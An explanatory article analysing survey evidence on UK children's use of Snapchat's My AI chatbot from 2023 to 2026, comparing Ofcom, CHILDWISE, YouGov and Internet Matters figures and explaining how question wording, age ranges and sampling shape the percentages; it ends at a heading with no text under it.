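# Children's use of Snapchat's My AI in Ofcom and Internet Matters surveys, 2023 to 2026

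## What My AI is and how surveys count the children who use it

My AI is the chatbot inside Snapchat, the messaging and photo-sharing app of the American company Snap. It is a generative AI tool, software that produces text, images or other content on request, and users write to it on the same screen where they write to their friends. In June 2023, half of UK online children aged 7 to 17 said they had used it, making it the most popular generative AI tool among children in Ofcom's *Online Nation 2023 Report* (2023). In later surveys, more children reported using ChatGPT than My AI. Children's use did change, but some of the difference may come from the surveys, because researchers did not ask the same age groups the same question each time.

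### A chatbot at the top of the chat feed

Snap released My AI on 27 February 2023 to subscribers of Snapchat+, the paid version of the app, which cost $3.99 a month according to Fortune (2023). Snap's launch announcement, *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), described it as an experimental feature running on GPT technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Snap suggested asking it for gift ideas, a recipe or a haiku about cheese, and apologised in advance for its "many deficiencies". The company warned that My AI could make things up and told users not to share secrets with it or rely on its advice.

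Seven weeks later, on 19 April, Snap opened My AI to all users worldwide for free. Subscribers were by then sending it nearly two million messages a day, according to Snap's *SPS 2023* (2023). The free version added features that matter when counting its users. People could rename the chatbot, design a cartoon face for it, and bring it into a group conversation by typing @ and its name, so that everyone there could see its answers.

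My AI's position in the app probably did more for its reach than any of these features. Snap pinned the chatbot to the top of the chat tab from the first release, as Papachristou (2023) reported in *Snapchat is getting into the AI game with an OpenAI/GPT-powered chatbot*, and the free version also appeared there, above conversations with friends. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, notes that My AI comes automatically with the app and that users who want to opt out must pay for Snapchat+. A child who already had Snapchat in the spring of 2023 therefore had My AI too, while ChatGPT still required a separate website and an account. My AI may have since become less prominent: Social Media Today reported that Snapchat might unpin it for people who do not use it. In October 2026 SOMI's *When AI Becomes Your Child’s Best Friend*, an article by a Dutch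 campaign group in dispute with Snap, still described a thirteen-year-old finding My AI in the chat feed.

Snapchat's minimum age is also 13, but many younger children use the app. In Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), a study that tracked children's devices, 35% of online children aged 8 to 12 opened Snapchat at least once in four weeks, as did 22% of those aged 8 and 9. A survey that starts at age 7 or 9 therefore includes many children who have access to the chatbot despite Snapchat's age limit, and many others who have no access because they do not have the app.

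Since April 2023, Snap has tried to adjust My AI to the user's age by having the chatbot take into account the birthdate on the account, which helps only if the birthdate is true. Ofcom estimated in 2023 that 22% of children aged 8 to 17 with a profile on at least one of the social media platforms it studied had a profile age of 18 or over. That estimate combines several platforms, so the share on Snapchat alone could be higher or lower.

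Parents had no way to block My AI when it first reached children. Snap had launched its parental tools, called Family Center, in 2022, and in April 2023 it was still preparing to show parents whether, and how often, their teenagers chatted with the bot. In January 2024, Snap announced in *Expanding Our In-App Parental Tools* (2024) that parents would be able to stop My AI from responding to their teen, with the rollout to follow over the coming months. Family Center covers users aged 13 to 17, according to the American broadcaster WSVN, so an account with an adult's birthdate falls outside it. The block could have lowered use from 2024 onwards, but only in families where a parent had set up Family Center and chosen to turn the block on.

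The UK government plans to ban social media for under-16s from spring 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) describes an Australian model for the ban that included Snapchat. None of the surveys from 2023 to 2026 reflects the ban.

### The organisations behind the figures

Ofcom is the UK's communications regulator. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it also checks whether websites and apps meet their duties to protect users. To do this, it needs to know which services adults and children use, and it publishes much of what it learns in a yearly report, *Online Nation*.

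Internet Matters is a not-for-profit organisation that helps parents and carers keep children safe online. Four British internet providers (BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media) founded it in 2014, and internet and technology companies fund its work. Its *Me, Myself and AI research* combined a survey of children and parents, focus groups with 13- to 17-year-olds, and user testing, in which researchers talk to a chatbot through invented child profiles and record its replies. The researchers ran two such profiles over 17 days on ChatGPT, My AI and Character AI, a service offering chatbot characters. User testing can show what My AI tells a child who asks about dieting, for example, but not how many children ask, so Internet Matters relied on its survey for that.

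CHILDWISE is a British research firm that specialises in surveying children. An organisation with only a few questions can buy space in an omnibus survey, which puts questions from several clients to the same sample of children. This is cheaper and quicker than recruiting children for a dedicated study, but the limit on questions leaves each client little room to follow up on what a child meant by "used".

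### Why device tracking misses My AI

Besides asking children what they do online, researchers can use passive measurement, in which software on a phone, tablet or computer records which apps and websites the user opens, how often and for how long. Ofcom takes its figures for people aged 15 and over from Ipsos iris, an industry panel that uses this method. For younger children, Ofcom began with a 2023 pilot of 162 children aged 8 to 12, then commissioned two larger studies of ages 8 to 14. The first included 692 children and the second 701, and each child was tracked for 28 days.

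The method has clear advantages over a questionnaire because it records visits that children might not report. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2025) notes that children may forget less memorable online activity or leave out things they would rather not mention, and that a survey can only ask about a small number of services.

Ofcom's tracking study records use app by app, and My AI is part of Snapchat rather than a separate app. In the 2026 study, 44% of online 8- to 14-year-olds opened Snapchat during the four weeks they were tracked, and those who did spent an average of 1 hour 27 minutes a day there. The data do not distinguish time spent writing to friends from time spent writing to the chatbot. Ofcom states that it cannot report on AI features built into other services, and names My AI as an example. The study's ranking of AI services puts ChatGPT first and omits My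 AI, but that omission is not evidence that children had stopped using it. In the 2025 edition, Ofcom referred readers to its survey results for figures on such built-in tools.

Passive measurement has other gaps. Most of the 701 children had only one device tracked, and the software does not work on games consoles, Chromebooks or Amazon Fire tablets. Some children may behave differently because they know someone is recording them. Ofcom also changed its recruitment and checking between the two larger studies, so it advises against comparing their results like for like, even though it ran them only a year apart with children of the same ages.

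Researchers outside Snap have to ask children whether they use My AI. Snap could produce a far better count because it stores conversations with My AI and holds a birthdate for its users, although some of those birthdates may be false.

### How the question shapes the percentage

A survey percentage is a share of a particular group, which researchers call the base. "Half of children" may mean half of all children, half of those who go online, or half of those who have said that they use AI. The percentage also depends on the period the question covers. "Ever used" counts everyone who has tried a tool at least once, while past-year and past-month use count only those who used it in the year or month before the survey.

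In a hypothetical group of 100 online children, 80 have used some AI tool, 60 have tried My AI at least once, 48 have used My AI in the past year and 24 have used it in the past month.

| Question about My AI | Share of all 100 children | Share of the 80 who have used any AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used (60 children) | 60% | 75% |
| Used in the past year (48 children) | 48% | 60% |
| Used in the past month (24 children) | 24% | 30% |

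The same children, with the same habits, can produce figures from 24% to 75%, depending on how a survey counts them. The 60% figure appears twice, with a different meaning each time. If one report gave the 75% figure and a later one gave the 24%, a newspaper could report a collapse in use even though no child's habits had changed.

An "ever used" figure also still counts children who have stopped using My AI. The share can fall only as children who have tried the tool leave the age group and younger ones who have not tried it enter, so it falls slowly. The ages 7 to 17 span about eleven school years, and one year group leaves each year. Even if every departing 17-year-old had used My AI and no child tried it for the first time that year, the share would drop by only about one-eleventh of the group, or nine percentage points. A larger one-year fall in "ever used" must be partly due to forgetting,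 chance or a change in the survey.

Fieldwork, the period in which researchers collect survey answers, often takes place months before the results are published. Ofcom published *Online Nation* 2023 at the end of November, but the children had answered in June, about two months after My AI became free. The chatbot was then less than five months old in any form, so any child who had ever used it had also used it in the past year. Two years later, a past-year question would leave out children who had used My AI in its first summer and never gone back.

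Survey results also depend on whether the questionnaire names My AI. Most surveys of this kind use a prompted list, a set of named tools from which children pick those they have used. Children cannot pick a tool that the researchers left off the list. Seeing a name jogs the memory, which can raise the figures considerably. When Ofcom asked users of video-sharing platforms whether they knew of any safety measures there, 42% said they did. The figure rose to 88% when the questionnaire listed a range of measures. That question was about awareness, not use, so the size of the increase does not carry over to chatbots, but a child who would not mention My AI unprompted may well tick it on a list.

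Chance plays its part too, because researchers question a sample and not every child in the country. The margin of error is the range within which the luck of the draw could move a result. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people in the base. With 1,000 children and a result of 50%, it comes to about three percentage points either way. With 100 children it is nearly ten. Ofcom's 2025 tracking study had about 100 children at each year of age, so its finding that 27% of 10-year-olds visited Snapchat in a month is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 18% to 36%. A gap between two surveys carries the uncertainty of both: if each has 1,000 respondents and a result near 50%, a difference of up to four points could be luck. The formula also flatters real surveys somewhat, since it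 takes no account of the families who decline to take part.

### What children may get wrong

A larger sample does not correct mistaken answers. Some children may not think of My AI as AI. A ten-year-old may see it simply as the thing at the top of Snapchat, and a child who has renamed it and given it a face may not connect it with the words "Snapchat My AI" in a questionnaire. The default name makes this mistake less likely, and it is probably more common with AI features that do not have "AI" in their name. The risk is greatest when a survey opens with a general question, such as "Have you ever used an AI tool?", and shows the list only to those who answer yes. Suppose that 12 of the 60 My AI users in the invented group have used no other AI tool and do not recognise My AI as one. They answer no and never see the list, so the share who have "ever used" My AI drops from 60% to 48%.

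Forgetting also lowers the figure. Because the chatbot is listed above a child's friends, the child may send it a single idle "hello", which is easy to forget a year later. Younger children may also not admit to using it because they are not supposed to have Snapchat, especially if a parent is helping with the answers.

Other errors push the figure up. A child may tick My AI because the name is familiar, or because everyone at school seems to use it. The word "used" is also ambiguous. If one member of a group chat calls in the chatbot and five others read its reply, those five could truthfully answer yes or no. How far the upward and downward errors cancel out is unknown. Researchers can compare children's answers about ChatGPT with the use that trackers recorded on other children's phones, but no such record exists for My AI outside Snap.

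## 2023: half of online children had used My AI

*Online Nation* 2023, which Ofcom published on 28 November 2023, took its figures on children's use of generative AI from CHILDWISE's summer omnibus survey. Ofcom's own poll on generative AI for the report covered only people aged 16 and over. In June and July 2023, CHILDWISE conducted online interviews with 1,504 boys and girls aged 7 to 17, plus 19 children who identify outside those two categories, and weighted the answers by age and gender. It found that 51% had used My AI, with a margin of error of about two and a half percentage points either way.

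ChatGPT came a distant second, and the two image generators on the list, DALL-E and Midjourney, reached 7% and 6%.

| Online children | Had used My AI | Had used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All aged 7 to 17 | 51% | 24% |
| Boys 7 to 17 | 48% | 34% |
| Girls 7 to 17 | 54% | 14% |
| All aged 7 to 12 | 30% | 19% |
| Boys 7 to 12 | 28% | 26% |
| Girls 7 to 12 | 32% | 12% |
| All aged 13 to 17 | 72% | 29% |
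| Boys 13 to 17 | 68% | 41% |
| Girls 13 to 17 | 75% | 17% |
| All aged 7 to 17, in the past month | about a third | 16% |

My AI's lead over ChatGPT varied widely by age and sex. Boys aged 7 to 12 were practically as likely to have used one as the other, while teenage girls were more than four times as likely to have used My AI as ChatGPT. Girls led boys by six percentage points in use of My AI, which is only just more than chance would readily produce, while boys led girls by twenty points in use of ChatGPT, which is far more.

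About two-thirds of the children who had tried My AI had used it in the past month, and the share was similar for ChatGPT, so an unusual number of children trying My AI only once does not explain why it ranked first. ChatGPT use may have been slightly lower because of the time of year. Audience data in the same report show that UK visitors aged 15 to 17 to the OpenAI website fell from 540,000 in May to 356,000 in July, and Ofcom suggests that the end of the school year might be the reason.

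Ofcom's press announcement, *Gen Z driving early adoption of Gen AI, our latest research shows*, said that 79% of online teenagers "now use" generative AI, but that figure includes anyone who had tried one of the four tools even once.

Among people aged 16 and over, the order was reversed. In Ofcom's poll of 2,116 internet users, which YouGov carried out from 9 to 12 June, 23% had used ChatGPT and 15% My AI. The question was also different. YouGov asked how often people used each tool, and Ofcom counted everyone who answered "rarely" or more. More men than women had used ChatGPT (30% to 17%) and My AI (18% to 12%). The gap between the tools was much smaller among 16- to 24-year-olds, 58% of whom had used ChatGPT and 54% My AI, according to AI for Education's *How Young People Are Using AI*, a short summary of Ofcom's findings.

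### Why My AI came first

Ofcom thought My AI was ahead "probably because it is the most accessible", since children reach it through Snapchat accounts they already have. It did not report asking children why they used the chatbot, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Some of it comes from the same report's figures for Snapchat use at different ages. If access explains My AI's lead, the chatbot should be popular in the age groups where Snapchat is popular.

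| Visited Snapchat (device tracking) | Had used My AI (surveys) |
|---|---|
| 36% of children aged 8 to 12 | 30% of children aged 7 to 12 |
| 71% of those aged 15 to 17 | 72% of those aged 13 to 17 |
| 21% of adults aged 18 and over | 15% of people aged 16 and over |

The two columns rise and fall together. The comparison is rough because the age bands do not match and the tracking covers about a month. The 36% comes from the small pilot study, which Ofcom did not weight, and the panel behind the 71% had only 90 members aged 15 to 17. These limitations are enough to explain why My AI appears to have slightly more teenage users than Snapchat. Taken at face value, the figures imply that most children on Snapchat had tried the chatbot within a few months of its release. But some children may have ticked My AI just because they had Snapchat, which would produce the same pattern.

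OpenAI released its ChatGPT app for iPhones in May 2023 and for Android only in July, so for at least part of the fieldwork children with Android phones had to use the website. The gap between boys and girls also fits the access explanation. Boys were well ahead in using ChatGPT, which children had to seek out, while girls were slightly ahead in using My AI, which was added to an app they already used. Girls also had more opportunity to come across My AI, since in the pilot, girls aged 8 to 12 who used Snapchat spent 93 minutes a day on it, compared with 60 for boys.

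Access can explain why My AI led among children and trailed among adults, most of whom do not use Snapchat. Children may also have liked My AI for other reasons, such as its chatty manner.

### Users below the minimum age

In the 7-to-12 group, 30% of children had used My AI, although all of them were too young for Snapchat under the company's rules. Judging from the published percentages, this group made up about half of the weighted sample, so roughly three in ten of the children who had used My AI were under 13.

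Children who join apps below the minimum age often give a false date of birth, as Ofcom's *Children’s Online User Ages 2023 Quantitative Research Study Technical Report* (2023) describes. In Ofcom's *Children and Parents* (2024), a yearly report on children's media habits, 31% of 8- to 11-year-olds said they had given a fake age to get into a new app or site, as did 48% of 12- to 15-year-olds. Among parents of 8- to 11-year-olds, 38% said they would let their child have a social media profile before the minimum age. Only about a third of all parents of 3- to 17-year-olds knew that the usual minimum is 13.

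A child may not need a Snapchat account to use My AI. Parents told Ofcom that 17% of 3- and 4-year-olds used Snapchat, presumably mostly on someone else's phone. An older child could likewise type a question to My AI on a sister's phone and later truthfully say they had used it.

The 30% probably averages over a steep rise with age. In the pilot tracking study, 13% of children aged 8 to 10 used Snapchat daily, compared with 42% of those aged 11 and 12. A 12-year-old Ofcom calls Suzy, one of the children it interviews on camera each year, said "I don't think I could live without Snapchat any more", although the app's minimum age is 13. Ofcom didn't give My AI figures for each year of age, so the share among seven-year-olds could be very low.

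### Four tools and a six-month window

Children could report using only the four tools on the list. Ofcom explains in a footnote that others were available, and that these four were prominent in public discussion when it was planning the research. The missing tools included Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard, which 11% and 9% of respondents had used in the poll of people aged 16 and over. A missing tool is therefore unlikely to have come close to My AI's 51% among children. The omissions matter more for the total, because 59% of children had used at least one of the four tools, but some of the other 41% may have used a different one.

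The answers at the bottom of the list suggest that people tick boxes freely. Midjourney required a subscription starting at $10 a month, yet 7% of 7- to 12-year-olds said they had used it, slightly more than the 5% of teenagers. Adults may be no more careful. Bard's share in the poll was 9%, but tracking data show that 2% of online adults visited it in March 2023 and 1% in May. Different periods and samples explain part of that gap, but some people were probably guessing or confusing one tool with another.

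If children did the same, My AI's 51% could be a few points too high. That is far too small an error to remove its 27-point lead over ChatGPT, especially as careless ticks would raise ChatGPT's figure too. ChatGPT's figure also looks plausible against the tracking data, though there is no comparable check for My AI's. In May, 540,000 people aged 15 to 17 visited the OpenAI website. That is just under a quarter of online people that age, not far from the 29% of teenagers who told CHILDWISE they had used ChatGPT.

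Ofcom also describes the period inconsistently. It writes in the text that children had "ever used" My AI, but gives the period under its chart as "Services used in the past six months". The two are equivalent for My AI, which was only about five months old when the fieldwork ended. But ChatGPT had been available since 30 November 2022, so a six-month count could miss a child who used it only that December.

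The effect on the ranking is small. About 170,000 people aged 15 to 17 visited the OpenAI website in December 2022, or roughly 7% of those online. Even if none of them had returned, adding them back would raise ChatGPT's share among older teenagers by seven points, much less than My AI's 43-point lead among 13- to 17-year-olds.

### A second survey, with a lower figure

Another Ofcom survey that asked children about AI finished interviewing the day before *Online Nation* came out. Ofcom published the survey's results in April 2024 in its report on children's media habits, which covered AI use for the first time. According to the technical report, Ofcom (2024), the research firm Critical Research questioned 1,990 children aged 8 to 17 through an online panel between 30 October and 27 November 2023. It reached them through their parents, but the children answered the questions about media use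 themselves.

Of those who went online, 46% had used AI:

| Online children aged 8 to 17 | Had ever used AI |
|---|---|
| Aged 8 to 11 | 33% |
| Aged 12 to 15 | 52% |
| Aged 16 to 17 | 59% |
| Boys | 49% |
| Girls | 42% |
| Middle-class households (ABC1) | 49% |
| Working-class households (C2DE) | 41% |

Children who had used AI could give more than one reason for using it. The most common was fun (45%), followed by school (37%), learning (35%) and trying it out (34%). Children from better-off households were more likely to have used it to learn (39% against 30%). These answers cover all AI tools, so they do not show what children used My AI for.

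The survey also cannot confirm that My AI was the most used AI tool. Ofcom's *Parents' and Children's Online Behaviours and Attitudes Survey 2023* had a single yes-or-no question on whether the child had ever used "Artificial Intelligence or AI technology like ChatGPT or Bard or My AI", so a child who had used only ChatGPT would also answer yes. The follow-up question covered what they had used AI for, but not which tool they had used.

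Ofcom also reported that children were twice as likely as adults to have used AI, at 46% against 23%. But the question to adults mentioned only ChatGPT and Bard. Some of the difference may come from leaving out My AI, which 15% of people aged 16 and over had said they used in June.

### How 59% and 46% can both be right

CHILDWISE found in the summer that 59% of children had used at least one of four AI tools. A few months later, Ofcom's survey found that 46% had used AI at all. The 13-point gap is too large to be chance, as samples of this size would rarely differ by more than four points. The other obvious differences between the surveys should have made Ofcom's figure higher, because Ofcom left out seven-year-olds, who are among the least likely to have used AI, and asked about any AI tool over any period.

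Differences in the composition of the samples do not seem to explain the gap either. CHILDWISE weighted its data by age and gender, while Ofcom also weighted by social grade and by where children lived. But Ofcom found a difference of only eight points between the two household groups, so even if CHILDWISE had over-represented middle-class children by twenty points, its total would have risen by less than two points. Differences between the panels in who agrees to take part could still account for some of the gap.

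The wording of the questions is the more likely cause. CHILDWISE reported a separate figure for each tool, so children had a specific name to recognise. Ofcom asked about "Artificial Intelligence or AI technology" first and gave the tools as examples. A child who thinks of My AI as part of Snapchat could say yes to CHILDWISE and no to Ofcom. Ofcom also listed "My AI" last and without the word "Snapchat", which made it easy to misread.

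If that is what happened, the gap should be widest among children who had used only My AI. The CHILDWISE figures imply that a larger share of girls than of boys were in this group. Among both girls and boys, 59% had used at least one of the four tools. The girls' shares for ChatGPT, DALL-E and Midjourney add up to 22%, so even if no girl had used more than one of those three, at least 37% of girls had used only My AI. Among boys, 34% had used ChatGPT, so at most 25% had used only My AI.

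The gap between the two surveys shows the same pattern. Girls' use of AI was 17 points lower in Ofcom's survey than in CHILDWISE's, while boys' was 10 points lower. The age groups do not match exactly, but the gap was also much wider among teenagers, who used My AI the most. In CHILDWISE's survey, 79% of 13- to 17-year-olds used at least one tool, compared with 52% of 12- to 15-year-olds and 59% of 16- and 17-year-olds in Ofcom's. Among younger children, the figures were 40% in CHILDWISE's survey and 33% in Ofcom's.

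This evidence is indirect, since nobody asked the same children both questions, but it suggests that many children who had talked to My AI would not have said they had used AI.

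## 2024: ChatGPT overtakes My AI

In 2023, YouGov polled only people aged 16 and over about generative AI for Ofcom, but the following year it polled children too. Between 7 and 13 June 2024, it asked 1,051 online children aged 8 to 15 in Great Britain when they had last used each of 16 tools. ChatGPT came first and My AI second, according to Ofcom's *Online Nation 2024 Report*, published on 28 November 2024.

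| Online children in Great Britain, past-year use | ChatGPT | My AI | Any of the 16 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aged 8 to 15 | 37% | 30% | 54% |
| Aged 8 to 12 | 32% | 21% | 46% |
| Aged 13 to 15 | 46% | 44% | 66% |

The third most popular tool reached 23%. The report gives past-month use only for all the tools together, at 29%.

### A lead that came from the under-13s

The seven-point gap between ChatGPT and My AI is too large to be chance. Because the same children answered about both tools, the margin of error for the gap depends on how many had used both. For a simple random sample it is

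1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − 2b − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who had used ChatGPT and My AI, b is the share who had used both, and n is the number of children. The two shares add up to 67%, yet only 54% of children had used any tool, so at least 13% must have used both. With b at 13%, the margin is 3.8 points either way, and a larger overlap would make it smaller.

YouGov also weighted its answers, which makes a sample somewhat less precise than its size suggests. In Ofcom's yearly survey of children's media habits, weighting reduced the precision of 3,406 interviews to that of 2,645, according to the technical report (Ofcom, 2025). A similar loss in the YouGov poll would widen the margin of error to about 4.4 points, still well below seven points.

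Among 13- to 15-year-olds, however, the two tools were only two points apart, with a margin of error of about six points if that group made up three-eighths of the sample. ChatGPT's overall lead came from 8- to 12-year-olds, where it was 11 points ahead. My AI's easy access helps only children who have Snapchat, and many younger children do not. Ofcom cites its 2023 survey, in which 30% of 8- to 11-year-olds used Snapchat, compared with 59% of 12- to 15-year-olds.

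The gap between boys' and girls' use of ChatGPT had also narrowed. In the YouGov poll, 42% of boys and 32% of girls had used it. That 10-point gap was half the size of the one CHILDWISE found in 2023, when 14% of girls had used it.

### What children used AI for

YouGov asked the 559 children who had used a generative AI tool in the past year why they had done so. Fun was the most common reason (63%), followed by help with schoolwork (53%). Children aged 8 to 12 were more likely than 13- to 15-year-olds to use AI for fun (67% against 58%) and less likely to use it for schoolwork (48% against 59%). Ofcom's text wrongly describes the 63% as a share of all online children, only 54% of whom had used any tool.

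The children also picked specific activities:

| Activity | Children aged 8 to 15 who had used AI |
|---|---|
| Finding information or content | 31% |
| Creating images | 30% |
| Exploring the technology | 28% |
| Just chatting | 28% |
| Creating new text | 20% |
| Seeking advice | 18% |
| Creative videos | 17% |
| Planning | 14% |
| Summarising text | 13% |
| Coding | 9% |
| Creating audio | 9% |
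| Emotional support or therapy | 6% |

These answers cover all 16 tools, so they do not show what children did with My AI. "Just chatting" is perhaps the closest to what Snap designed My AI for, and children chose it more often than AI users aged 16 and over did (28% against 17%). But some of those children may have been chatting with other tools, such as Character.AI or ChatGPT.

### How much of the fall comes from the change of ages

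My AI's 30% was 21 points below the 51% of 2023, but Ofcom warned in a footnote that the two surveys had different questions and age ranges and were "not directly comparable". In the same passage, Ofcom concluded that "the initial surge of interest in My AI has not been sustained" and that fewer children were using it.

The effect of the age ranges can be estimated. CHILDWISE's 51% covered ages 7 to 17 and so included 16- and 17-year-olds, whom YouGov left out of the children's poll. CHILDWISE found that 30% of 7- to 12-year-olds and 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used My AI. The ages 8 to 15 contain five years from the younger band and three from the older one, which gives

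(5 × 30% + 3 × 72%) / 8 ≈ 46%

The change of ages therefore accounts for about 5 of the 21 points. Similar sums for ChatGPT and for any tool give the following:

| | 2023, ages 7 to 17 | 2023, reweighted to ages 8 to 15 | 2024, ages 8 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| My AI | 51% | 46% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 23% | 37% |
| Any tool listed | 59% | 55% | 54% |

The calculation gives each year of age equal weight. Applied to the two age bands for 2024, it reproduces the published 30% and 37%. For 2023, it gives 49% for ages 7 to 17 instead of 51%, probably because teenagers made up slightly more than five-elevenths of CHILDWISE's sample. About two of the five points may therefore reflect the make-up of that sample.

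It also assumes that use was even within each age band, which is unlikely. If only 10% of seven-year-olds but 80% of 16- and 17-year-olds had used My AI in 2023, the average would be 34% for ages 8 to 12 and 67% for ages 13 to 15. The result would still be 46%, because the two errors cancel out. It would be 48% if only the figure for seven-year-olds held, and 44% if only the figure for 16- and 17-year-olds did.

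That leaves a fall of about 16 points. Chance could account for around four of them at most.

### What else changed between the surveys

The most important difference between the two surveys is probably the period each question covered. CHILDWISE's 51% included practically everyone who had ever tried My AI, while YouGov's 30% included only those who had used it since June 2023. A child who tried the chatbot in the first seven weeks after it became free and never used it again would count in the 2023 figure but not in the 2024 one.

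There may have been many such children. In the CHILDWISE survey, about a third of those who had tried My AI had not used it in the past month. If that was also true at ages 8 to 15, and none of the lapsed users returned, the 46% would fall to about 31%, almost exactly the 2024 figure. This is an extreme case, because it also assumes that no child started using My AI over the following year.

The share could not have fallen this far if children had accurately answered an "ever used" question. Between the two surveys, one of the eight year groups turned 16 and left the age range. If 72% of that group had tried My AI and none of the eight-year-olds replacing them had, the share would have fallen by only nine points, to 37%. At least seven of the 16 points must therefore come from children who had stopped using My AI, children who forgot they had used it, or differences between the surveys.

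Ofcom's description of a surge that did not last also refers to children who tried the chatbot in the spring of 2023 and then dropped it. Ofcom may well be right, but the two percentages exaggerate the decline because the 2023 figure includes children who had already stopped using the chatbot. Some who dropped the chatbot may have stopped using AI altogether. In the 2024 poll, 54% had used an AI tool in the past year and 32% said they had not used one. The other 14% had last used one longer ago or did not know.

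The change of research firm may also have contributed. CHILDWISE's figures seem high compared with Ofcom's other surveys. Averaged in the same way across ages 8 to 15, Snapchat use was about 45% in Ofcom's 2023 survey, so CHILDWISE's 46% for My AI would mean that slightly more children had used the chatbot than used the app it is part of. A few children may have used My AI on someone else's phone, but more likely the two samples differed or some children in the CHILDWISE survey ticked My AI without having used it.

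The figures for total use suggest the same thing. The share of children who had used any listed tool was 55% in the reweighted 2023 figures and 54% in 2024, even though the list had grown from four tools to 16 and ChatGPT had gained 14 points. This could be because some children had used only My AI and then stopped, or because CHILDWISE's method tends to produce higher figures. If the method raised all the 2023 figures, use of My AI fell by less than 16 points and use of ChatGPT rose by more than 14.

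The longer list is a less convincing explanation for My AI's fall. It seems to have encouraged children to tick more boxes, and careless ticking would raise My AI's share. At least 10% said they had used each of the 16 tools, including specialist ones such as AlphaCode, which writes computer programs, and Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters. The average child who had used AI reported almost five tools, compared with one and a half from CHILDWISE's list of four.

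The change in coverage from the UK to Great Britain makes little difference to the results. Northern Ireland made up 3% of the weighted sample in Ofcom's *Parents' and Children's Online Behaviours and Attitudes Survey 2024*. Even if My AI had been 20 percentage points more popular there than in Great Britain, excluding Northern Ireland would have lowered the result by less than one point.

None of these differences readily explains why the two tools moved in opposite directions. A sample of children less interested in AI, or a stricter question, should have lowered ChatGPT's share too. My AI went from 23 points ahead of ChatGPT at ages 8 to 15 to seven points behind, a swing of 30 points. In each survey, the figures for both tools come from the same children.

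### A smaller fall among people aged 16 and over

YouGov also polled people aged 16 and over in June of both years, which is a better comparison. In that age group, use of My AI fell from 15% to 11%, while use of ChatGPT rose from 23% to 33%. My AI dropped from second place to third, behind Microsoft's Copilot. Each poll included more than 2,000 people, so a four-point fall is about twice what chance would readily produce.

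The questions still differed. Ofcom based its 2023 figure on how often people used each tool, so someone who had tried My AI once and lost interest could answer "never". That figure therefore probably included fewer lapsed users than CHILDWISE's did. The list of tools also grew between these polls.

My AI lost roughly a quarter of its users in this age group. A proportional loss among 8- to 15-year-olds would have reduced its use from 46% to 34%, accounting for 12 points of the 16-point fall. Children need not have behaved like adults, but the comparison suggests that a good part of the fall was real.

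### Overall use of AI kept growing

In its next yearly report on children's media habits, published in May 2025, Ofcom found that half of online children aged 8 to 17 had used AI, up from 46% a year earlier. Critical Research interviewed the children through an online panel between 7 October and 3 November 2024. It used the same method as in 2023, so this comparison is more reliable than the one between CHILDWISE and YouGov. The four-point rise is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce in samples of this size.

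The 50% figure is based on 2,246 children. The share who had used AI was 34% at ages 8 and 9, 48% at ages 10 to 12, 60% at ages 13 to 15 and 58% at ages 16 and 17. Ofcom attributes the increase mainly to 13- to 15-year-olds, just over half of whom had used AI the year before. Girls had almost caught up with boys, at 49% against 51%, after trailing by seven percentage points in 2023. More girls may have started using ChatGPT, or more may have come to think of My AI as AI.

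Children who had used AI were also more likely than the year before to have used it for school (45%, up from 37%) or to learn (45%, up from 35%), while the share who had used it for fun was roughly unchanged at 48%. The increase in use for school would fit a move towards ChatGPT, but Critical Research did not ask which tool the children had used.

Ofcom's *Children's Online Behaviour and Attitudes (COBA) Survey 2024* kept the 2023 wording, in which My AI was only an example in a single question about all AI. A child who had used only My AI in 2023 and only ChatGPT in 2024 could therefore have answered yes both times.

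## 2025 and 2026: the Internet Matters report and later surveys

My AI was the third most widely used chatbot in *Me, myself and AI*, a report on children's chatbot use that Internet Matters published on 13 July 2025. In April and May 2025, Internet Matters asked 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 how familiar they were with each of nine named chatbots, and counted those who answered "I've used this before". The results show whether a child had ever used a chatbot, but not how recently.

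| Had ever used | All aged 9 to 17 | Aged 9 to 12 | Aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43% | 39% | 46% |
| Google Gemini | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| My AI | 31% | 25% | 35% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Any chatbot | 64% | 58% | 68% |

Internet Matters did not publish the figures for teenagers. They are calculated from the other two columns and the number of children aged 9 to 12 (394 of the 1,000), and are accurate to about one percentage point. None of the other five chatbots on the list, including Character.AI and DeepSeek, exceeded 8%.

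ChatGPT's 12-point lead over My AI is far too large to be due to chance. At least 10% of children must have used both, so the margin of error for the gap is at most 4.5 points. Gemini's lead over My AI is only one point. If a fifth of the children had used both, the margin would be about three points, so the two are effectively tied for second place.

Among 9- to 12-year-olds, Gemini was six points ahead of My AI. That gap is borderline, because the margin of error is roughly five to seven points, depending on how many children had used both. Among teenagers, My AI was if anything slightly ahead of Gemini. As in 2024, My AI did worse among under-13s, many of whom do not have Snapchat.

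### Vulnerable children used My AI more

Internet Matters also compared 188 children it calls vulnerable with the other 812. It uses the term for children who have an Education, Health and Care Plan (an official support plan for a child with special educational needs), receive special educational needs support at school, or have a physical or mental health condition that needs professional help.

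| Had ever used | Vulnerable children | Other children | Gap in points | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% | 41% | 7 | 8 |
| My AI | 41% | 28% | 13 | 8 |
| Google Gemini | 36% | 30% | 6 | 8 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 23% | 19% | 4 | 7 |
| Character.AI | 17% | 6% | 11 | 6 |

Of the four most used chatbots, My AI is the only one for which the gap between vulnerable children and others is not easily explained by chance. Internet Matters found that vulnerable children were also much more likely to use chatbots designed as companions, such as Character.AI. My AI appears in a list of friends, so it may appeal to them for similar reasons. But the gap may instead exist because the vulnerable children were older or more likely to have Snapchat, and the published figures do not rule that out.

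### A share that should not have fallen

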